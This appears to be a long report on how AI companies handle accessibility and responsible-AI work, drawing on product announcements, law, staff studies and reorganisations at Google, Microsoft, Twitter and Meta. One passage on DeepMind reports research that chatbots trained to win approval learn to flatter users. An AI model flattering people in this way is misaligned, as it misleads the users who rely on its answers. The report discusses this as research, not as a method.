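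Google's announcements are similar. *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* (Ghosh, 2025) presented a version of TalkBack, the Android screen reader, that uses Google's Gemini model to answer users' questions. Google also updated Expressive Captions, at first only in English in four countries, according to Android Central's *Google brings Gemini and other accessibility tools across Android devices*. A later Google newsletter announced that the captions had reached 65 more languages on YouTube, where they mark 25 kinds of non-speech sound, such as applause.

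Google's Project Euphonia comes closer to changing the model itself. In 2025 Google open-sourced the project's code so that other developers could build speech recognition for people with unusual speech patterns, or adapt it to one person. This can produce a better model for the people a developer is building for, but Google's own speech recognition stays the same unless Google also trains it on such speech.

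Changes made to a general AI product for disabled users can spread well beyond them. Typing to Siri began in 2017 as an accessibility setting, and in 2024 Apple made it a standard way to use the assistant. Meta, by contrast, adapted an existing mass-market product. In May 2025 it added a setting to its glasses that makes their AI describe scenes in more detail, mainly for blind people.

Model changes are the rarest, partly because disabled people's problems with a model may begin in data that nobody collected with them in mind. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examines one such case. App developers should attach a text label to every button so that a screen reader can say "search" or "delete", but they often don't, and a blind user hears only "button". The paper looks for these missing labels in the data that developers use to build computer-use agents, AI systems that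 operate software on a person's behalf. It treats the gaps as both a barrier to people and a flaw in the agents' training data. Earlier researchers had found that missing labels on image buttons were widespread in Android apps, and two teams had each audited more than a thousand apps for accessibility defects.

Apple promotes the new Voice Control partly as a way round missing labels, since a user can describe what a button looks like. That helps people immediately, and they should not have to wait for every developer to repair every app. It may also reduce the pressure on developers to add labels. A company that wanted to change its model could add the missing labels to its training data, train a second agent on the corrected data and compare how often each agent completes a task for a blind user.

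### Apple's labels and who vouches for them

Since 2025, Apple has let developers use Accessibility Nutrition Labels on an app's App Store page to show which accessibility features the app supports. The labels cover nine features: VoiceOver, Voice Control, larger text, a dark interface, cues that do not depend on colour, sufficient contrast, reduced motion, captions and audio descriptions.

Developers assess their own apps. Apple's *Overview of Accessibility Nutrition Labels* tells them to list an app's common tasks, including logging in, buying something and changing settings, and then try each one with each accessibility feature. They may claim support for a feature only if people can complete all the common tasks with it. A blind user of a to-do list app, for example, would have to be able to add a task, change its due date and mark it as done. If developers are unsure whether a task is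 common, Apple suggests they ask whether they would rush out a fix if users could not complete it.

These criteria are demanding, but the checking is weak. Developers are responsible for keeping their labels accurate, and Apple's reviewers can ask for a correction if a label may be intentionally misleading. Apple does not require an independent test or a trial with disabled users. Developers also have a reason to overstate their apps' accessibility, because the App Store treats an app that claims VoiceOver support as more relevant to a search for "VoiceOver note taking apps".

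Honest developers can also misjudge an app's accessibility. *Practitioner Views on Mobile App Accessibility* (2026) surveyed 110 developers in 43 countries. Most recognised that accessibility matters, but they typically tested for it late in development. The main obstacles were limited expertise and a lack of formal requirements. Apple's criteria could help with the lack of requirements, but a developer who has never used a screen reader may still misjudge whether an app works with one.

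The labels are voluntary for now. Apple plans to make them compulsory for new apps and updates but has given no date. Until then, a missing label could mean that an app is inaccessible or that the developer never filled in the form. If a developer has declared nothing, the app still gets an accessibility section, with a note that the developer has not indicated support. Apple's *About the accessibility information shown for apps in the App Store* explains the system to customers, who are the most likely to discover that a label is false.

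Like WCAG, the labels do not measure whether an AI app's output is accurate. A chatbot could earn the VoiceOver label because a blind person can type a question and hear the reply, even if its descriptions of photographs are often wrong.

### What the law requires

The European Accessibility Act, which national authorities enforce, has applied since 28 June 2025 to computers, smartphones, e-readers, online shops, consumer banking and several other products and services. Microsoft says it prepared by updating products such as Windows, Teams and Outlook. Because the company ties this work to a specific law, its account is better evidence of outside influence than most consultations provide, but the influence was on interfaces. The act does not list chatbots by name, and it may apply more easily to the web page where a consumer buys a chatbot subscription than to the model.

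The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk AI, which includes software for hiring and for deciding who gets public benefits. Providers must make these systems meet the EU's existing accessibility requirements. The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027. Providers of general-purpose models have no equivalent duty, so the obligation covers a finished hiring tool but not the language model inside it.

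American law is older and less specific about technology. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bans discrimination by employers, by state and local governments, and by businesses open to the public. Courts disagree about whether a business that exists only online counts as open to the public, so it is unclear whether a company must make a stand-alone chatbot accessible. The rules for government are clearer. In April 2024 the Justice Department adopted WCAG 2.1 at level AA for the websites and apps of state and local governments, including those that contractors supply. Federal agencies have to buy accessible technology under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act. Here too companies often assess themselves, since vendors usually show that they comply by filling in a standard template about their own product.

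Complaints about AI have so far centred on hiring. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed one in Colorado against the software company Intuit and Hirevue, whose video interviews Intuit used. The ACLU said that a deaf employee seeking a promotion asked for human captioning and did not get it, and that she was turned down and received feedback advising her to practise "active listening". Intuit denied the allegations, and Hirevue said that Intuit had not used its AI scoring. Derek Mobley's case against Workday concerns how the software allegedly judged him, not whether he could use it. An applicant could face both problems, so a company that provided captions would still have to test how its software scores people.

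### How far the two programmes meet

Microsoft has partly joined its accessibility and responsible-AI work. In 2025 it formed the Trusted Technology Group from its Office of Responsible AI and its teams for privacy, safety, regulation and fundamental rights, according to GeekWire. The group now also covers accessibility, and Lay-Flurrie, Microsoft's former accessibility chief, became its head in February 2026.

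An accessibility reviewer checks whether a blind person can operate an image generator, while a responsible-AI reviewer should check whether it depicts disabled people only as patients. Their aims sometimes conflict. For example, a privacy rule that stops an AI assistant from describing strangers' faces protects the strangers, but it also denies a blind user information that everyone else in the room can see. If separate teams handle privacy and accessibility, the privacy team may set the rule before anyone consults a blind person.

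Microsoft's reporting does not yet show much joint work. Its 2026 transparency report mentions the company's disability and accessibility teams once, in the Copilot Health case study. The section "Tuning into new voices" lists consultations with young people, everyday users and AI builders, but not with disabled people as a group. Microsoft also added tests for "fair representation of people" to its internal platform. These tests might cover disability, but the report does not say whether they do. Lay-Flurrie had been in charge for only about five months when the reporting period ended in June 2026, so next year's report will be a fairer test of joint work.

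### "Disability dongles"

The designer and disability advocate Liz Jackson coined the term "disability dongle" in 2019 for a well-meant, elegant device that solves a problem disabled people did not have. A typical example is the stair-climbing wheelchair, which attracts admiring press coverage, although a ramp would serve most wheelchair users better, costs less and also helps people with prams. Gloves that turn sign language into speech have drawn similar criticism. Deaf people have to wear them so that hearing people need not learn to sign, and the gloves miss the facial expressions that carry part of the grammar.

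The "disability dongle" criticism is partly about who chooses the problem. A firm can test a device with dozens of disabled people and still produce a dongle if its engineers had already decided what to build. The criticism is also that the disabled person has to adapt while the building or app stays as it was. By that standard, AI that guesses what unlabelled buttons do is useful but partly a dongle, because the buttons stay unlabelled.

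The companies do have good examples of products that disabled people helped shape. Microsoft developed the Xbox Adaptive Controller, released in 2018, with groups such as AbleGamers and Warfighter Engaged. Warfighter Engaged had already been modifying controllers by hand for injured veterans, so the demand came before the product. Amazon's Show and Tell, from 2019, lets a blind person hold a tin up to an Echo Show and ask what it is. Amazon says the idea came from blind customers, and it worked on the feature with a centre for blind people in California. Blind people were also involved in designing Microsoft's Find My Things, which learns to recognise a user's own belongings.

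Apple's best case from 2026 is a feature that lets people who cannot use a joystick steer a power wheelchair with their eyes, using its Vision Pro headset. Team Gleason, a charity for people with the paralysing disease ALS, has followed eye-driven wheelchairs for a decade. Pat Dolan, who has lived with ALS for ten years and sits on the charity's patient advisory board, called the option to control his own wheelchair "gold". Apple chose that quotation for its press release, but the need is real, and people with ALS had been asking for such systems long before Apple offered one.

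Price and reliability will determine how many of them benefit. The headset went on sale at $3,499, the feature launches in the United States with support for only two makers' drive systems, and Apple intends it only for "controlled environments". The same announcement included a much simpler product that needs no AI, a phone grip that the Los Angeles designer Bailey Hikawa developed with people whose disabilities affect their grip, strength or mobility.

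## What staff say in interviews and surveys

Company reports rarely mention warnings that managers ignored or consultations that came too late to matter, but employees see both. Since 2019, researchers have interviewed and surveyed thousands of people who build AI. These workers' accounts suggest that responsible-AI work has become a recognised job at many companies, but that companies still tend to put product launches first when the two conflict.

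### A review of 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) brings together most of this research. It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. The field grew from two papers in 2019 to 49 in 2024.

Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three papers reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and two used controlled experiments. Nearly all the evidence is therefore what staff say about their own work. An engineer can describe a fairness test she ran or a manager who refused her the time for one, but few of these studies were designed to test whether the product then did less harm.

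Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for the review. They know the field well but have a stake in how it is seen. They report many findings that are unflattering to the industry, though a team with no ties to a large technology firm might have been more reluctant to call some of the changes "success stories".

The studies also cover a narrow group of people. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. Most of the 161 dealt with older, predictive machine learning rather than generative AI, so there is least evidence about the staff who work on the models that most people now use. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the pace of work may create different pressures.

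### From volunteers to job titles

The early studies describe improvised work. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Eleven did their responsible-AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Most said their employers acted only after bad press or pressure from regulators. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in models being prepared for release. One person collected screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and shared them with influential colleagues.

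Deng and colleagues find more studies from 2023 onwards that describe specialist roles and regular procedures. The change is clearest in fairness testing, which checks whether a system treats some groups worse than others. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested for fairness. Some developers discovered biases "by happenstance", and others began checking after an informal chat at work. Later studies describe standard testing procedures, routine use of fairness software and checks on training data at the start of a project.

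At some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets. This addresses a complaint from 2019, when volunteers told Rakova and colleagues that they did not know how to fit this work into their performance reviews.

Some of the apparent progress could come from sampling. A researcher who looks for responsible-AI specialists in 2024 will find people whose employers pay for such work, and they will describe more of it than a mixed group did in 2019. The best check on this is a study by Emmanuelle Vaast, who in 2023 returned to the same 26 practitioners she had interviewed in 2020. They thought that AI developers in general had come to treat ethics as more important, though this is still a perception.

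Skills have not kept up with awareness. More than 120 of the 161 papers found that even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lacked the necessary expertise or training, and the review gives several examples of what can go wrong:

- Data scientists trusted charts from a tool meant to explain a model, although they did not fully understand them, and used the charts to explain away suspicious behaviour.
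- Developers ran every fairness measure in a software package without knowing what each one meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair.
- Some participants tried to remove bias by deleting the field that recorded a person's sex. This often fails, because a model can pick up the same information from other data.

In all three cases, the company could have truthfully reported that it had tested its model.

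### When the launch date wins

More than 120 papers reported that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how this happens. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology and consulting firms.

Product teams were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but problems began when a recommendation threatened a deadline. Correcting a biased dataset may require new data, new labels and several weeks of staff time, all of which product managers usually control. Teams also tended to ask for advice late, for instance between training a model and releasing it. Interviewees had much better experiences when a team consulted them while it was still deciding what to build.

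Several interviewees recalled problems for which the right solution was not to use AI in that feature at all, but few people have the authority to say so. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews, several groups recommended that people at many levels, from ordinary employees with whistleblower protection to board members, be able to veto an AI system without being overruled.

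Companies add to the pressure by judging teams on measures such as revenue or monthly users, which seldom reflect the benefits of responsible-AI work. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company whose business depended on keeping people engaged. To act on concerns about harm, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its AI products alone than by slowing them down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, so the default was to carry on.

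Even willing engineers did not know what fairness score they had to reach. When one interviewee recommended fairness software, they asked him, "Is it 80%? 85%?" There was often no legal standard or agreed answer. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships the work depended on. James, an interviewee, had three bosses in three months.

Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director they call Siva at a large technology company. He had never consulted the company's fairness team and said ethical problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias. The researchers then contacted ten product managers they knew at large firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but product managers can delay a launch.

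Staff who object can suffer personal consequences. One interviewee, Dave, had started the work on AI ethics at his company. He left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel products, without the seniority or legal protection to do so safely. Many interviewees thought people from marginalised backgrounds ran the greatest risk. These employees may also feel the strongest duty to speak up, because they have experienced discrimination themselves.

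This evidence comes mainly from staff who had reason to feel obstructed, and the study includes few of the managers they blamed. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of non-disclosure agreements. Confidentiality can also hide successes. If a review stopped a harmful product, the company would have good reason to keep that secret, and the staff involved might be unable to mention it.

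Ali and colleagues cite a survey that comes closer to measuring results. In 2022 Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini found that 80% of the algorithm auditors they surveyed had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. An auditor would count towards that 80% after just one such recommendation in a whole career, so it would be more useful to know what share of all recommendations were not carried out.

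The 2026 review confirms most of these findings. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners still described deadlines that left time for only superficial bias checks, and understaffed teams in which people burned out. Start-ups had even less time and staff to spare than large firms. The finding that firms lack formal processes now looks dated. Only a small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a compulsory assessment that sent sensitive products to a committee, much as Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review does. Deng and colleagues find such procedures more often in recent studies.

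### What persuades managers to pay

According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners win support mainly by making the work quicker and easier, pointing to long-term profit and reputation, showing that customers want it, or warning that the law requires it.

Staff who appeal to profit often change their vocabulary. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked on AI ethics at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed appealed to the fear of scandal, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. They also argued that fixing a fault before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards.

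Customer demand can be more persuasive because it is immediate. In two recent studies in the review, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers asked for it. Regulation can work before it takes effect, since the prospect of scrutiny leads some companies to create roles and write policies. The practitioners in Ali and colleagues' study agreed that regulation would make leaders take the subject seriously, especially if it came with fines. But some worried about crude rules, such as one forcing every platform to collect users' demographic data.

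These arguments work much better for some groups than for others. A bank that buys a lending model can demand that the developer explain the model's decisions, but the person whose loan the bank refuses is not the developer's customer. Unless the law protects that person or a newspaper takes an interest, an employee can offer a sceptical manager little except a moral argument. Several studies in the review also warn that companies persuaded by profit may adopt fairness tools mainly for publicity.

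Legal pressure has a similar weakness. Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman's research on American discrimination law, which found that employers responded to vague legal duties by setting up human-resources procedures. Courts accepted these procedures as evidence of good faith even where little else had changed. The review suggests that responsible AI may be starting to follow the same pattern. It recommends that regulators make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, so that completing paperwork is not enough.

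### Whom the teams hear from

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They found that companies consulted outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with the law. They also analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International. These recommended involving outsiders to share power with affected people, understand where a system would operate, foresee risks, build trust and allow public scrutiny.

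Most of the survey's questions were about one system that each participant had worked on, which makes it harder to describe good intentions instead of actual practice. Its weak point is recruitment. Of the 130 participants, 99 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific could not filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on screening questions.

In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) looked at participation by members of the public. Between September 2022 and January 2023 they interviewed 12 people, nine who worked at companies developing AI and three outside experts. They concluded that companies' efforts were piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions. The interviewees could list methods such as citizens' juries, but few had used them. They most often mentioned consultation about a product's design or usability,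 generally with subject experts. Such consultation is usually the lowest of the four levels of participation.

The interviewees gave several reasons. Participation takes time and money, no particular team was responsible for it, and many staff had no training in working with communities. Some feared exploiting the people they invited. There was also little incentive to publish what a company had learned, since it might count as intellectual property.

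General-purpose models made it harder to consult the public. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company did not find it useful. Staff on product teams said they got clearer answers because people could picture how the product would affect them. These accounts support Suresh and colleagues' proposal to move participation to narrower settings.

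The most damaging accounts in the study are about companies that did consult affected people. An employee on one well-funded project was told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. The same employee described the company's attitude to consultation as "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." Both quotations come from one person at one large company, so they are evidence that this happens but not of how often.

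Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, and most of those who accepted were already interested in the subject. This makes the main finding more convincing. If enthusiasts could name so few examples of participation, it was probably even rarer elsewhere, as Kallina and colleagues also point out. This inference would not cover work that interviewees knew about but felt unable to discuss.

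Companies have since begun to involve users more. Deng and colleagues found little evidence of this before 2022, but later studies describe users taking part in testing, red teaming and "user-engaged auditing", in which a company asks users to look for harmful behaviour that its own staff might miss. Deng had examined this kind of auditing in a 2023 study with other colleagues. Some companies also use customer service complaints in their audits or keep databases of failures that users report.

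Involvement is still mostly indirect and late. User-experience researchers usually collect people's views and pass them on, often after the team has settled the main features. Users can point out faults, but they have little say in what the company builds or how it governs the system. This revises the 2023 finding about how much involvement takes place, but does little to change the finding about how much power users have.

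Companies rely on customer support and ordinary user research for feedback, but they rarely designed either to detect unfairness or other harms. For example, users might have to file a complaint under billing, login or technical faults. A user who suspects that a chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in her dialect would have to choose one of these, and the responsible-AI team might never see her message.

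Teams also have difficulty finding the people most likely to be harmed. To learn whether a product fails a marginalised group, a team may need to recruit members of that group, but many companies restrict the collection of demographic data. This protects users' privacy but leaves the team unsure whom to invite. Managers may be reluctant to show unfinished features to outsiders, and staff who want to run an audit with users often don't know what approvals or safeguards they need.

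Outside experts and data annotators face other obstacles:

| Group | What gets in the way | Signs of change |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | High fees, timetables that do not match the project's, and privacy rules that stop developers sharing data with clinicians | More collaboration in healthcare and with specialists in regulation |
| Data annotators | Tight deadlines, contractors who stand between them and the AI team, and few ways to object to biased labelling instructions | Some teams have revised pay, offered mental-health support or improved communication |

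Deng and colleagues found that companies engaged users, experts and annotators more often than any other outside groups. The review does not list affected people who are not users, such as the job applicants in the Workday case, as a separate group. Because these people do not open support tickets or attend user tests, companies would have to seek them out.

Acting on what people say is harder now that firms build AI products by adapting other companies' models. The firm adapting a model may hear from its users but know little about how the developer designed it, while the developer may never see the users' data. One proposed remedy is an algorithm review board, modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects, where outsiders could take part in high-stakes decisions. Such boards remain rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority.

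### Whether staff can speak for the public

When a company does not ask affected people what matters to them, its employees have to guess. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) tested how well AI practitioners' priorities match the public's. The survey covered 743 people chosen to represent the US population (516 after removing those who failed attention checks), 755 online crowdworkers (607 after removal) and 175 AI practitioners (140 after removal).

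Participants first picked the five most important values for AI from a list of 12. They then rated values in four situations: a clinic predicting disease, a bank predicting whether people would repay loans, a company targeting advertisements and a streaming service recommending films. Finally, they chose between conflicting values, for example when a more accurate system would need more private data.

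In the representative sample, 76% put safety among their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often. In the four situations, they also tended to rate responsible-AI values as less important than the public did. These differences were modest, and the situation, the group a person belonged to and their background together explained no more than 15% of the variation in ratings of any value.

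Hiring a more representative workforce would probably close only part of the gap between practitioners' and the public's ratings. Women and Black respondents rated most of the values as more important, and having fewer of both in the practitioner sample accounted for about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings. Practitioners were also more likely to lean liberal (52%, compared with 26% of the public), which explained about 27% of the difference in how the two groups viewed fairness. People who had experienced discrimination rated fairness no higher than other people did, although they were more likely to put it ahead of privacy. An employee's background therefore doesn't reliably show what a whole community would say.

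Of the original 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter, so the sample was not random. People who respond to a call about responsible AI may care more about fairness than their colleagues do. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in two later surveys, from 2024 and 2025, ranked fairness and transparency below reliability, safety and accessibility, which gives some reason to suspect such a bias. The evidence that staff and the public differ is stronger than the evidence about which values staff prefer.

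A better survey of the public would not settle every design question either. Most people might accept a small loss of fairness for a more accurate system, but the few who suffer the errors would not. Jakesch and colleagues similarly warn that opinion research can inform ethical reasoning but cannot replace it. They suggest that developers should have to justify a decision that goes against a widely held preference.

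### Accessibility inside AI teams

Accessibility specialists are almost absent from this research. Deng and colleagues meant to cover accessibility, but their published search terms do not include the word, so they could easily have missed studies of accessibility teams. Their review does not cover whether accessibility staff can delay a release or how they work with the people who train models.

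In *Responsible AI in the Software Industry*, De Morais Leça, Bento and de Souza Santos (2024) looked beyond the usual Western firms. In mid-2024 they interviewed 25 people working on four AI projects at a large South American software company. Two of the 25 had disabilities and four were neurodivergent. The researchers did not ask directly about responsible AI, which makes rehearsed answers less likely. Inclusiveness, including accessibility, was prominent in the answers. Nobody explicitly mentioned privacy, which comes first in the surveys that Deng and colleagues compared.

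One participant recalled that "they paid for us to have sign language classes" so that staff could communicate with an interpreter. Another said the team had never had a stage for identifying bias because they expected to notice it during general checks of the model's behaviour. Sign-language classes can help developers understand deaf users, but developers need to test the model with deaf users to find out whether it works for them.

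## What happened when teams were moved, cut or automated

Staff interviews suggest that responsible-AI teams tend to be overruled when they get in the way of a launch. Reorganisations provide separate evidence, because reporting lines are easier to establish than what a manager said in a meeting. They can still mislead, since a company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere, or keep the team and ignore it.

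### Google, 2020 to 2026

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research team. In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and in December Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her.

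In February 2021 Google put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as a move to stabilise the teams. According to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, Croak, a vice-president of engineering, was to lead a new centre of expertise in responsible AI. Google fired Mitchell the day after the reorganisation became public, saying that she had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of the company.

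Google therefore formally strengthened its responsible-AI structure while losing the two people who had led its best-known team. The dispute concerned a research paper, not a product launch, so it is weak evidence about who could change a model. But Google was about to build much of its business on the technology the paper criticised, and other employees could see what had happened to two senior colleagues.

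In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in a note to staff, *Building for our AI future*, that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other teams to its central Trust and Safety group, where it was putting more money into AI testing. Two months earlier, Google had stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after the chatbot drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers, so the company had an obvious reason to want better tests before release.

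The move was a sensible response to a common complaint in the staff interviews that product teams ask for advice too late. In the same note, Google told employees not to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics" at work. It had just fired 28 people over protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and the warning was presumably meant for protesters. But it might also have made reviewers more cautious about objecting to colleagues' plans, which is their job.

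Some evidence suggests that working inside DeepMind helps. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who joined the laboratory in 2017, has argued that a chatbot trained to win users' approval will learn to flatter them, because that is the easiest way to get it. Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that this research has influenced how Google trains Gemini, which would be a model change. Google's February 2026 report says Gemini 3 flatters less but gives no figure, and Gabriel's share of any improvement is unknown.

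In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would hand over the laboratory's daily running to Koray Kavukcuoglu and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Hassabis said he wanted time for the big picture. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence.

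Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which runs its lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter's summary of the Journal's story, says that the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically.

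Staff told managers that the transfer would weaken their independence and leave them knowing less about what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports concern that the team would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, likewise reports fears about the team's access. Google responded that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

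Google said its 2024 move would bring responsibility staff closer to the models, and that its 2026 move, in the opposite direction, would bring them closer to one another. The case for the 2026 move is that a central team can apply the same tests to Gemini, Search and Android, and its members do not answer to the managers whose launch they might delay. But global affairs has to argue Google's case to governments, and a worrying test result makes that harder.

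Policy and safety work may already have overlapped at DeepMind. Stanford's undated biography *Tom Lue* describes a DeepMind vice-president who oversees legal, public policy and frontier-safety governance teams. The bigger loss for the 90 people could be daily contact with developers. Some of them evidently thought they needed to stay in DeepMind to do the job well, although a few may simply have preferred to work in a research laboratory.

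Little has become public since early September, when the transfer was due. It is unclear whether the team still sees models early in training, and whether it has a seat on the DeepMind forum that approves their release.

### Closures at Microsoft, Twitter and Meta

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team helped designers and engineers apply Microsoft's AI principles to products. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and had shrunk to around seven in a reorganisation in October 2022. At the time of the reorganisation, an executive told staff that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. Microsoft replied to the reports that it still had its Office of Responsible AI and had put more people on responsible-AI work across its product teams.

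The team had warned that Microsoft's planned image generator could hurt artists by imitating their styles, and suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees told Platformer that the company launched the tool in test markets without blocking these prompts. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to deal with the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft changed the tool in some other way.

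Twitter's cuts were more abrupt. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and laid off about half of its 7,500 employees a week later, saying it was losing more than $4 million a day. The layoffs included the whole accessibility experience team and all but one member of the machine-learning ethics team. One person could hardly have kept up the ethics team's work, which had led to changes in the product. After users complained that Twitter's automatic cropping of pictures favoured white faces, the company's researchers tested it and found a modest preference for white people and for women. Twitter largely stopped using the cropping tool in 2021.

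Meta broke up its responsible-AI team in November 2023, as The Information first reported. Earlier layoffs had reduced the team, and there is no firm public figure for its size. Most remaining members joined the generative AI group, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said the change would help it meet its future needs and that the staff would continue to support responsible AI across the company. Of these closures, Meta's looks most like an attempt to spread the work through product groups, since these staff kept their jobs and moved to work alongside developers. However, they may have spent most of their time there getting products ready to launch.

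### Meta's automated risk review

For years, Meta staff checked whether planned changes to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading material, and developers could not release a change until those reviewers approved it. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reported, citing internal documents, that the company would automate up to 90% of these assessments.

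Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. It usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. People do not review projects by default, but they still review some, for instance when the risks are new or the product team asks for more feedback.

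Microsoft also uses an automated process to match products to requirements, so automation alone does not determine how strict a review is. The bigger change at Meta is that product teams gained authority reviewers used to have. eMarketer's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*, citing The Information, reported that privacy teams might also lose their say over delaying launches. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that the company judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

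Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents NPR saw showed Meta considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. They also suggested that users in the European Union would have more protection, because Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products there. European law requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly, so this exception suggests that regulation can preserve a reviewer's authority when a company would otherwise reduce it.

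EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that AI cannot do these reviews well because a reviewer has to understand who will use a product and whom it will affect. A good assessment can also lead a company to drop a plan. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy employee, was more favourable, telling NPR that automation could cut duplicated work and that people can only review so much, but that the systems needed human checks.

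Human review at Meta had not been especially reliable either. EPIC points out that Meta changed its rules on chatbots having sexual conversations with minors only after press reports. Reuters found in August 2025 that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved guidelines allowing its chatbots to have romantic chats with children. It is therefore useful to compare the automated system with the reviewers Meta actually had.

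By March 2026 the new system was Meta's normal way of working. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), written by the executive in charge, describes tens of thousands of reviews a year, with AI doing "a first pass" in most cases. Experts check the AI's accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems. Meta wants manual work to become "the fallback". The company had cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025, and Business Insider reported that Protti told staff automation had reduced the need for some of those jobs.

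Protti writes that the system finds risks earlier and produces "dramatically better outcomes", but gives no numbers. Meta could check this by having experienced reviewers assess a random sample of projects that the AI approved, without seeing the AI's decision. The share they would have stopped or changed would be an outcome measure. For a fair comparison, Meta would need to run the same check on projects that people had approved.

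### The political turn of 2025

NPR links the plan to a wider change at Meta. Employees heard about it soon after the company ended its fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hate speech, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was courting President Trump. Competition and a long-standing push to use more AI also drove the plan, so it is hard to tell how much politics contributed.

The effect on diversity programmes is much clearer. In January 2025 Trump signed orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in the federal government and among its contractors. Meta had ended its own programmes ten days before he took office. It moved its chief diversity officer, Maxine Williams, to a job covering accessibility and engagement. In February Google dropped its targets for hiring people from under-represented groups, citing its obligations as a federal contractor. Apple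 resisted, and its shareholders voted down a proposal to abolish its programmes.

These decisions concerned employees rather than models, but they could affect products indirectly if fewer people from marginalised groups help to build them. Any effect would probably be small in the short term. Jakesch and colleagues found that the workforce's make-up explained only part of the gap between practitioners' priorities and the public's.

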